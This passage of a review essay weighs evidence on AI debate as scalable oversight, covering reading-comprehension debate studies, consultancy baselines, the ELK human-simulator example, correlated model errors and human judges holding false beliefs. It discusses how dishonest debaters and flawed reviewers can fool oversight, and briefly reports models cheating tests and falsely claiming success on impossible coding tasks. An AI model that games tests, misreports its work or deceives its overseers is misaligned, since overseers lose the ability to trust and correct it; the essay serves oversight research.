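Experiments meant to test premises have to be able to detect a false one. Irving complained in 2025 that the oversight experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues note that most debate experiments used the QuALITY reading test and simple protocols with few levels of argument. When a short quotation can settle a question, a dishonest debater has little opportunity to build a long chain of claims. Good results on such questions are therefore weak evidence that obfuscation is rare.

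Barnes wanted experiments in which well-trained judges study each case in depth and are expected to reach the right answer very reliably. Researchers who only want to show a significant improvement over a baseline need many examples, so each has to be quick and shallow. An improvement from 70% to 75% accuracy could be significant even though the judge would still be wrong a quarter of the time. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case, suggested asking whether a certain textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater may offer a different but valid proof, so although the question has a known answer, the judge has to decide which approach is more natural, much as someone weighing research advice would.

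The main objection to this view is that a theorem about debate does not show that people satisfy its premises. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their result implies debate works if judges are good enough, but that whether people are good enough is an empirical question. They worried that judges might believe whatever fits their existing opinions. Tests of human bias and results from models trained to persuade a judge are both relevant to that worry. Irving has since given an example close to the safety assessment that a company's AI agents might write. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work. If judges share that optimism, even M, with every argument written out, could approve a bad scheme, and a debate that matched M perfectly would approve it too.

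Theory makes the missing ground truth easier to supply, because an experimenter only needs to know whether human judges are right about the narrow questions where a debate's branches end, not whether a whole safety assessment is correct. Researchers can collect those questions by observing where trained debaters take their arguments. But to measure how often the judges are wrong, researchers still need a way to answer a sample of the questions more reliably than the judges do, and debaters trained to win may well end on questions where that is difficult.

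## The view that success on known answers says little about unknown ones

In a May 2026 paper on automated safety research, Bowkis and colleagues argue in detail against assuming that a method which scores well on work people can check will also do well on work they cannot. They do not single out debate, but the group includes Irving, Buhl and Pfau, who developed much of the theoretical case for it.

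Bowkis and colleagues start by distinguishing kinds of task. Proving a theorem is a crisp task because experts reliably agree on whether a proof is correct. Recognising a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task because nobody can fully specify what makes the answer right, but people still judge it well. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers could train models directly to write well, because people can tell good writing from bad. This is their reply to people who take current models' good writing as a sign that skill spreads from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

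### Measuring one task and predicting another

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Nobody can reliably grade the designs, so the company trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because it can grade those predictions. The two tasks look alike, and an agent that predicts well may have learned what makes models lie. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may only have learned how models behave on bad tests. To find out which it learned, the company would have to grade the designs, which it can't do reliably.

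If judges using an oversight method such as debate reach 90% accuracy on reading questions, the claim that they would also reach 90% on safety assessments is still a prediction, and it needs a reason beyond the first score.

Scientists often make predictions like this and correct them later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on such corrections, because the first sign of a mistaken assessment may be the harm done by the released model. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), is more hopeful about experimental work, which looks like normal science and which people have a good record of evaluating. But that record includes years of follow-up. Carlsmith's optimism seems reasonable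 for routine experiments, which researchers can safely repeat, but it is harder to extend to the decision to release a model, which has to be right the first time.

### Mistakes that get past reviewers

Training for approval can make reviewers look better than they are. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 20 of every 100 reports, and reviewers notice 10 of these. Training then removes every kind of mistake they notice. The true error rate has halved, but the reviewers now catch none of the remaining mistakes and approve every report. A researcher with an answer key would measure an error rate of 10%, while a company without one would measure zero. If an earlier study had found that these reviewers caught half of all mistakes, that result would no longer hold.

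AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. A reviewer who has thought of the problem can easily check file names, but models can also pick up on clues in a text that are too subtle for a reviewer to notice.

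A company might ask several AI systems to review the work to catch such mistakes, but this helps less if the systems' errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n forecasters have equal error variance and each pair's errors correlate at r, the error variance of their average forecast is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single forecaster. With three forecasters, that is 33% if their errors are independent but 85% at a correlation of 0.77, so the second and third models add little.

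Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from 2014 work by Mannes and colleagues, which used different questions. Some of the correlation also comes from the events, since a surprising result makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Other evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree on the wrong answer more often if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, although harder questions increased the similarity only slightly. An experiment with today's models could therefore overstate how well a panel of stronger ones would work. But researchers found this trend using questions with known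 answers, which suggests that such questions can reveal a method's weaknesses as well as hide them.

### Questions that somebody could check

If questions with an answer key differ in kind from the rest, adding more of them to a test will not show whether a method works on the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example of a method that gets every checkable question right and fails on the others.

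In the example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each action it could take. Its developers add a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

This training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the diamond into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. People are right about the training scenes, so the two reporters always agree on them. But if the system finds a plan in which someone swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. Both would score 100% on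 another 10,000 scenes that people can judge correctly. If people had mislabelled a few training scenes, the human simulator would fit the labels better than the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues claimed only that the scores cannot rule out the human simulator, not that training would produce it. Sandwiching can rule out some human simulators. If novices label the training scenes, a reporter that imitates novices will fail wherever they are fooled and experts are not. Checking its answers against the experts' will reveal those failures, but the same check will not detect a reporter that imitates experts.

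Real experiments show a milder version of the problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied ways to get true answers from a model using either no labels or labels for easier questions only. One of their test sets mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. Some methods separated right solutions from wrong ones well, but all of them were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics, which a test with only mathematics would have missed. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic. In a more natural test, the methods had to judge whether statements from a fact-checking website were true, and nearly all of them sorted the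 statements by political leaning instead.

Tasks with no honest solution can also change how a model behaves. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports on two models released in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A benchmark of only solvable tasks would not show how often this happens. The researchers could measure it without a correct solution to compare with because they knew the tasks were impossible.

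Work that experts have to grade by hand is harder to check than benchmark questions but easier to check than superhuman ones. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. They tested models on the everyday work of their research group, Epoch AI, and the best model averaged 65%. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. High benchmark scores did not fully translate into good performance even on work that Epoch's staff could judge.

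One might hope to measure how performance changes as checkable questions get harder, then extend the trend to questions without known answers. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of models to estimate the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks, then divided each benchmark into ten levels. In their formula, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)), which is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when ability is one unit higher. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

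Training helped most on questions of similar difficulty to the training questions. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and sometimes the trained model did worse than it had before training. Hase and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that training on easy questions was often almost as good as training on hard ones, though they too thought the gains might decline over a large enough gap. Kordi and colleagues used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may generalise better. They also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that models find hard, so a trend based on human ratings of difficulty could be a poor guide to how a model will do at the next level of difficulty.

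### Answers that give themselves away

Even on checkable questions, a judge can score well without assessing whether the answers are correct, because right and wrong answers may differ in style and the judge can learn to recognise the style. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 benchmarks with a simple classifier that was not given the questions. The classifier used six features of each answer: its length, average word length, variety of words, frequency of hedging, number of negations and whether it began with a negation.

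They measured the result by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

On HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones, the AUC was 0.973. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so most of the invented answers could be identified by their length. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA. On TruthfulQA, a widely used test of common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.715, mostly because of negations. This is partly reasonable, since the right response to a misconception is often "no". On two other benchmarks, BoolQ and PIQA, the AUC was close to chance, at 0.525 and 0.509.

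Namjoo and colleagues tested whether such cues could mislead a model by preparing 131 new pairs of answers in which the false one had the style of a true TruthfulQA answer. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using a different language model's internal representation of the text. On these reversed pairs, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 26.7% to 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier with the lowest accuracy had scored 63.4% on ordinary new pairs. Its accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to 45.0% when the researchers trained it on TruthfulQA without the most revealing pairs.

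If the wording of a benchmark's answers hints at which ones are correct, researchers who use it in an oversight experiment may attribute success to debate that actually came from the wording. Comparing the judge's accuracy with and without the debate helps, because the cues are present both times. The comparison helps less if the judge has learned to rely on those cues during training, and AI agents that do research by trying to raise a score can find such shortcuts too. Researchers can also test the benchmark for cues before they start, although Namjoo and colleagues warn that an AUC near 0.5 rules out only the cues their six features can detect.

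### What would support the prediction

The sceptical case is strongest against relying on a score alone. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), Pfau said the usual approach is to train models where someone can verify the answers, use them where nobody can, and "sort of hope that it works out". Pfau proposed combining theory with experiments instead, as in the safety case for debate. Known answers are useful for some of those experiments.

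Failures on known questions can also be informative. If honest debaters lose when a short quotation would settle the matter, anyone who expects them to win an argument about a whole safety assessment has to explain why. But this reasoning requires the known questions to be easier in the respects that matter. A method may fail because the model was too weak to help or because the benchmark rewarded a misleading cue. Kordi and colleagues also found that training on hard questions often improved results on hard questions while results on easy ones stayed the same or got worse, so failure on easy questions does not always mean failure on harder ones.

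Bowkis and colleagues themselves want more experiments with known answers. They suggest using tasks that experts can grade but non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching, and research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ends. Researchers could train models on several easier tasks and see which kind of training best prepares them for the solved problems. Older models would allow more of these tests, because more research has appeared since their training. They also propose an experiment in which one team tells an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help, which would show what kinds of error get past review.

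Such experiments would test predictions about how skill transfers between tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues also want a theory that explains when it does. If a theory correctly predicted the results for many pairs of tasks, there would be some reason to trust its prediction for a task nobody can grade. The theory would still need to explain why training has not produced the human simulator, which passes every test that people can grade.

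## Does hiding a text from the judge imitate a gap in expertise?

How an experimenter makes the judge less expert than the debaters affects whether results on questions with known answers carry over to questions without them. For several years, most debate studies did this by letting the debaters read a whole story and showing the judge little or none of it. Careful readers can agree on what happens in a story, so the answer key is fairly reliable.

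The debaters may quote passages from the story, and software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text. These verified quotations are the only part of the debate that the judge can take on trust. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not find out.

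### From no gain to a clear lead

The first studies with human judges found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to read stories from the QuALITY reading test and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with up to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer. The 194 judges could open the story but had only 90 seconds to use it.

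Judges saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both sides' quotations and arguments. Quotations improved their accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

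The writers had argued independently, and judges might have done better if they had seen the writers answer each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, gave 16 judges up to five minutes for each decision and let them abstain. When judges had the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also read both rounds of argument, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, but the differences were not significant.

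One of the questions shows that a quotation cannot prove something is absent from a story. The question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. The dishonest writer quoted the ship mentioning its masters and suggested that these were probably bounty hunters. The honest side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is true, and a judge could confirm it by searching the story, but without the story the judge would have to decide whom to believe.

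Michael and colleagues put judges in that position in 2023 by hiding the story completely. Nineteen people, most of them from a university debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could question both sides and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. The researchers left out questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle. Judges nearly always began close to 50% confidence. They ended up right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was significant, but the consultancies began months after the debates and involved a somewhat different mix of people.

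Judges saw less of the story in debates (3.5% on average) than in consultancies (5.8%), so seeing more of it does not explain debate's lead over consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, a dishonest debater's opponent has a reason to quote that evidence.

Debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Debate can therefore fail to beat consultancy because the consultant is bad at deceiving people, and the result might not hold for later models that are better at it.

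Khan and colleagues improved language models' debates by having the models write 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive version. Both the model judges and the 21 human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. The table includes each study's nearest equivalent to a judge without debate.

| Experiment | Judge without debate | Consultancy | Debate |
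|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, 90 seconds with the story (2022) | 73.3%, with quotations | Not tested | 71.7% |
| Two turns, five minutes (2022) | 74.8%, with quotations | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Human debaters, story hidden (2023) | About 50%, initial belief | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debaters, story hidden (2023) | About 50%, initial belief | 80% | 78% |
| Selected arguments, model judges (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
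| Selected arguments, human judges (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate did not necessarily become much more useful between the second row and the last. In 2022 the judges without debate already had the quotations and some access to the story, so the experiments measured only the benefit of adding arguments. Judges in the later experiments started with neither arguments nor evidence, so the measured benefit includes both.

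Khan and colleagues separated the effect of quotations from that of arguments in a further test with a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, more accurate when they could do both, and most accurate when they could only quote. Debaters' own arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest side. This suggests that much of debate's success with hidden texts comes from showing the judge the right passage. The contest between debaters still had a role, since each side chose quotations to defeat the other, much as the debaters in the 2018 experiment chose which pixels to reveal.

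The same question arises about the paper's best-known result. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more, but they became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The theory of debate predicts this, and the researchers could measure persuasiveness without an answer key by counting how often each debater won. But the stronger debaters also used more verified quotations. When winning depends on finding the right passage, skill favours the side that has a supporting passage to find.

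### Taking the hidden text away

Kenton and colleagues checked whether these results depended on the hidden text. They kept three tasks with a hidden text and added six in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The added tasks included mathematics problems, logic exercises and university-level questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. Four models acted as judges, three of them weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

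Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. On the hidden-text tasks, it also beat the judge's own unaided answers, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. On the five text-only tasks without a hidden text, Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than alone, GPT-3.5 did significantly better, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. On the questions about images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

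Kenton and colleagues rely most on the results from the two middle judges, because Gemma may have been too weak to learn anything from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. With the middle judges, debate had little or no advantage. Using more persuasive debaters also made less difference on these tasks than on the hidden-text ones. The models had no special training as debaters or judges, so these results do not show what debate could achieve with such training.

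### What debate has to beat

Debate appears to work on all nine tasks when it is compared with consultancy, but compared with direct answering, it appears to work mainly when a text is hidden from the judge. Both comparisons use the same judges and debates. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

A small model shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of questions on which an adviser argues for the right answer, *a* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. With two options per question, the judge's accuracy is

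*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

In ordinary consultancy *p* is one-half, so accuracy is (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. Consultancy therefore measures only whether the judge can tell right advice from wrong. A judge who trusts both equally scores 50%, however knowledgeable the adviser is.

Now suppose an adviser would choose the right answer to 84 of 100 questions, which matches Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Kenton's text-only tasks without a hidden text. The other numbers are invented. The judge gets 70 right alone and 75 after a debate, and accepts a single adviser's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

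| Comparison | Calculation | Judge's accuracy | Debate's lead at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 | 50% | 25 points |
| Direct answering | Judge works alone | 70% | 5 points |
| Open consultancy | 84 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.2 | 70.4% | 4.6 points |
| Plain deference | Always accept the adviser's choice | 84% | −9 points |

The judge judges debates equally well in every row, but a paper could call debate a large success if it reported the first comparison, or worse than doing nothing if it reported the last.

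Plain deference is a hard baseline to beat, but it is not a form of oversight, because the deferring judge accepts all 16 of the adviser's mistakes. If the debate judge were 75% accurate both when the adviser is right and when it is wrong, it would reject 12 of those mistakes, along with 21 right answers. Deference is therefore the better choice for someone who needs answers now. It would not help a developer who used the verdicts to train the adviser, because it rewards every answer the adviser gives.

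Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off when the model chose which side to argue. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the model's choice when it was wrong as when it was right. In the debate version, where an opponent argued against that choice, judges caught many more of the model's mistakes but accepted fewer of its right answers. Open consultancy was more accurate overall on hidden-text tasks because the model had chosen correctly 88% of the time.

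The 84% also comes from a model that developers had trained to be honest. A deceptive model might be right just as often on ordinary questions and wrong on the few that affect its goals. Making the consultant wrong half the time is a reasonable way to test whether judges can resist such a model, but it overstates how badly people would do with the advisers they have now. To show whether debate improves on current practice, a study needs to compare it with direct answering and open consultancy.

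### Two attempts without a hidden text

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used open consultancy as its main comparison and let the judge see everything the debaters could see. The questions were 976 programming problems, which automatic tests could check, and 120 puzzles with known solutions from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver has to produce a grid. One model, the proposer, solved the problem and defended its solution. A second, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why, so neither model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

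They scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones. Each F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of solutions the judge correctly puts in that category, FP the number it wrongly puts there and FN the number it misses. If 60 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, the average of 0.75 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones.

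Macro-F1 prevents a judge from scoring well by always agreeing. But in the same example, a judge that switched from always agreeing to tossing a coin would raise its score a good deal, to about 0.5, without judging any better. Where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, it cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that they rejected stayed roughly the same. Judges who had merely become less agreeable would have rejected more right solutions too.

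Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
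| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% | 53% |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points because consultancy improved, though it remained significant.

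Elasky and colleagues explain the split by arguing that debate needs a critic that is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's objections. In the pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage was not enough on its own.

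The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions held or failed together in them, so it cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, which a judge that copied the critic would match exactly. The transcripts indicate that these judges did more than copy, but their scores give little sign that checking made them better than the critic. A single opening statement from the critic produced almost the whole gain, and replies made no measurable difference, so the experiment is better evidence for independent criticism than for extended debate.

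The researchers suggest testing both conditions before relying on debate. People can look for the second by reading how a judge reaches its verdicts, but they need ground truth to test the first. Suppose a critic and a judge disagree about 20 solutions out of 100. If the critic is right about 15, a judge that adopts the critic's view gains a net 10 correct verdicts. If the critic is right about only five, the judge loses 10. A company without an answer key would see 20 disagreements in both cases. It could run the test on similar problems with known answers, but would then have to assume that the critic keeps its advantage on the problems the company cares about.

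Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried to make the weak judge's job easier. They regard a difference in information as a poor substitute for a difference in ability, so they used very hard exam questions that the judge could read in full. Two stronger models answered each question independently, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which exactly one was right. In their version of debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judge then read the exchange and chose an answer.

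| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant, no judge | 64.6% |

The judge scored much higher with debate than alone, but this may be only because debate narrowed its options to two answers. One of the two was always right, so a judge that picked between them at random would have scored 50%.

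Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed very little. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. When they did, GPT-4o-mini, one of the two main judges, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models had agreed on the correct answer. Accepting the more accurate model's first answer would have been slightly better, but that would require knowing which model was more accurate. A company might have a good idea of this from other tests.

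Jiang and colleagues also state that the method assumes the models reason in good faith. When both models settle on a wrong answer, the judge hears no argument against it. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution. The 12.9-point average lead is good evidence that two cooperative models can often work out which of them is right, but much weaker evidence that a less capable supervisor can check them.

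### Access to facts and the ability to reason

One way to tell whether a judge lacks expertise or only information is to give it everything the debaters have. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 48% without the story and 92.5% with it, so it could already understand the material and had lacked only access. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges did best, better than after any debate, when they could read the article themselves. If the missing document is enough to bring a judge close to expert accuracy, the experiment has tested how well debate conveys facts to a judge that can already understand them.

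Having read material that the judge has not is a real part of expertise. A reviewer of automated safety research might face more experiment logs than anyone could read, and one verified line could show that a script had failed. The reviewer would then be in a similar position to Michael and colleagues' judges, who usually reached the right answer after seeing a few per cent of the story. An opponent who knows the logs and wants to win has good reason to find that line. This works only if software can check the line against a trusted record and the reviewer can see why it matters.

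The reviewer also has to decide whether ten experiments together show that a model is safe, and no passage in the logs contains the answer. Having all the logs would not help a reviewer who cannot follow the statistics. Kenton and colleagues' version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows the difference between lacking a text and lacking expertise. They turned GPQA into a hidden-text task by giving the debaters an expert's written explanation of each right answer, so a debater could quote the hard reasoning. They remarked that this made the questions much simpler.

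Their error analysis covered 12 debates about logic exercises in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical mistake. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use that information. Pointing to the right passage may settle a question about a story, but in these debates, even after the honest debater pointed to the right step, the judge still had to work out that it was wrong.

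Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a limited kind of expertise gap and that larger differences in knowledge or reasoning might change the results. Carro and colleagues think the gap should come from differences in several abilities. Using a weaker model as the judge is a convenient way to create such a gap, but the model may not fail as a person would. Elasky and colleagues used only judges from the same developer as the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also used related models, and it warns that people supervising a superhuman system may make different kinds of mistakes.

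## Do human judges reach the truth despite mistaken beliefs and persuasive tricks?

People who judge a debate often have an opinion before it starts, and an argument's style can sway them as well as its content. Most early debate experiments avoided prior opinions by asking about stories the judges had never read. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested people who already had a view, people who knew which answer the model preferred, and people who read deliberately slanted arguments.

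### Beliefs about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people and chose 34 who held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. Each judged whether specific claims were true, for instance that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks do. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles and labelled them. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Judges could question it over three rounds. The study also covered claims about climate change, but the human results below are for COVID-19.

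| Judges' general view | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, with accuracy 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but the difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, they kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

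The sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than the others at the start, so their general outlook had not led to many more errors about these claims. Someone can doubt official advice on vaccines and still know that a surgical mask filters better than a cloth one. The study shows that debate can help people with sceptical views, but it only weakly tests whether debate corrects the errors that such views cause.

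### Starting half the judges with a false belief

Carro and colleagues chose questions on which a false general belief leads naturally to a false specific answer. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft has to choose between two statements about the United States in the 1970s. The first is that the country banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The second is that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The second statement is false, but it fits the mistaken belief better.

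Participants first said which general statement they believed. If one group was too large, the researchers removed some of its members at random, so that roughly half of the judges held the false belief. This left enough judges in each group to measure both how often debate corrects people who start out wrong and how often it misleads people who start out right.

The split also lowers the starting accuracy and enlarges the gain, so neither figure describes the general public. Before the debate, the 47 judges with the true general belief chose the right specific statement 61.7% of the time, and the 45 with the false belief did so 20.0% of the time. Their combined accuracy was 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. After the debate, the two groups scored 70.2% and 44.4%, or 57.6% combined. If 80% of the judges had held the true belief, the same rates would have given 53.4% before the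 debate and 65.1% after it, a gain of 11.7 points instead of 16.3.

Because the judges started below 50% accuracy, a debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%, producing more than half of the observed gain. But guessing would also have turned about 19 of their 38 right answers into wrong ones. Only four judges switched from right to wrong, while 19 switched from wrong to right. The debate therefore did more than confuse the judges, although most of those who began with the false belief were still wrong afterward.

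After consultancy, judges' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. The two groups differed at the start, however. In the consultancy group, 60% of judges held the true general belief, and those with the false belief were right more often than those with the false belief in the debate group. The study's 507 participants were split across five separate experiments, so this comparison includes 172 people, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

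Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, so it is unclear whether debate changed the underlying belief or only the answer to the question debated.

AI judges gave mixed results with the same debates. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though not significantly, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate. When models were instructed to hold the false general belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model in this position may be following its instructions rather than weighing the arguments.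 Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated their human participants. These judges scored 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants. How well an AI judge stands in for a person with a mistaken belief seems to depend heavily on the model and the instructions.

### Knowing which answer the model prefers

In these debates, judges did not know which side the model would have chosen for itself, but a person supervising a real system often would know or could guess. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with open consultancy, and told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

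In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers picked the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three right and one wrong, or 75%. People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better to accept its direct answers.

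Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, a kind of one-round debate. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly higher than the 69% for the other participants. But on the questions that the model got wrong, they were clearly more accurate than people who had not read both arguments. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated. The result on these questions is still more relevant to oversight than the overall score, although they made up only a quarter of the total.

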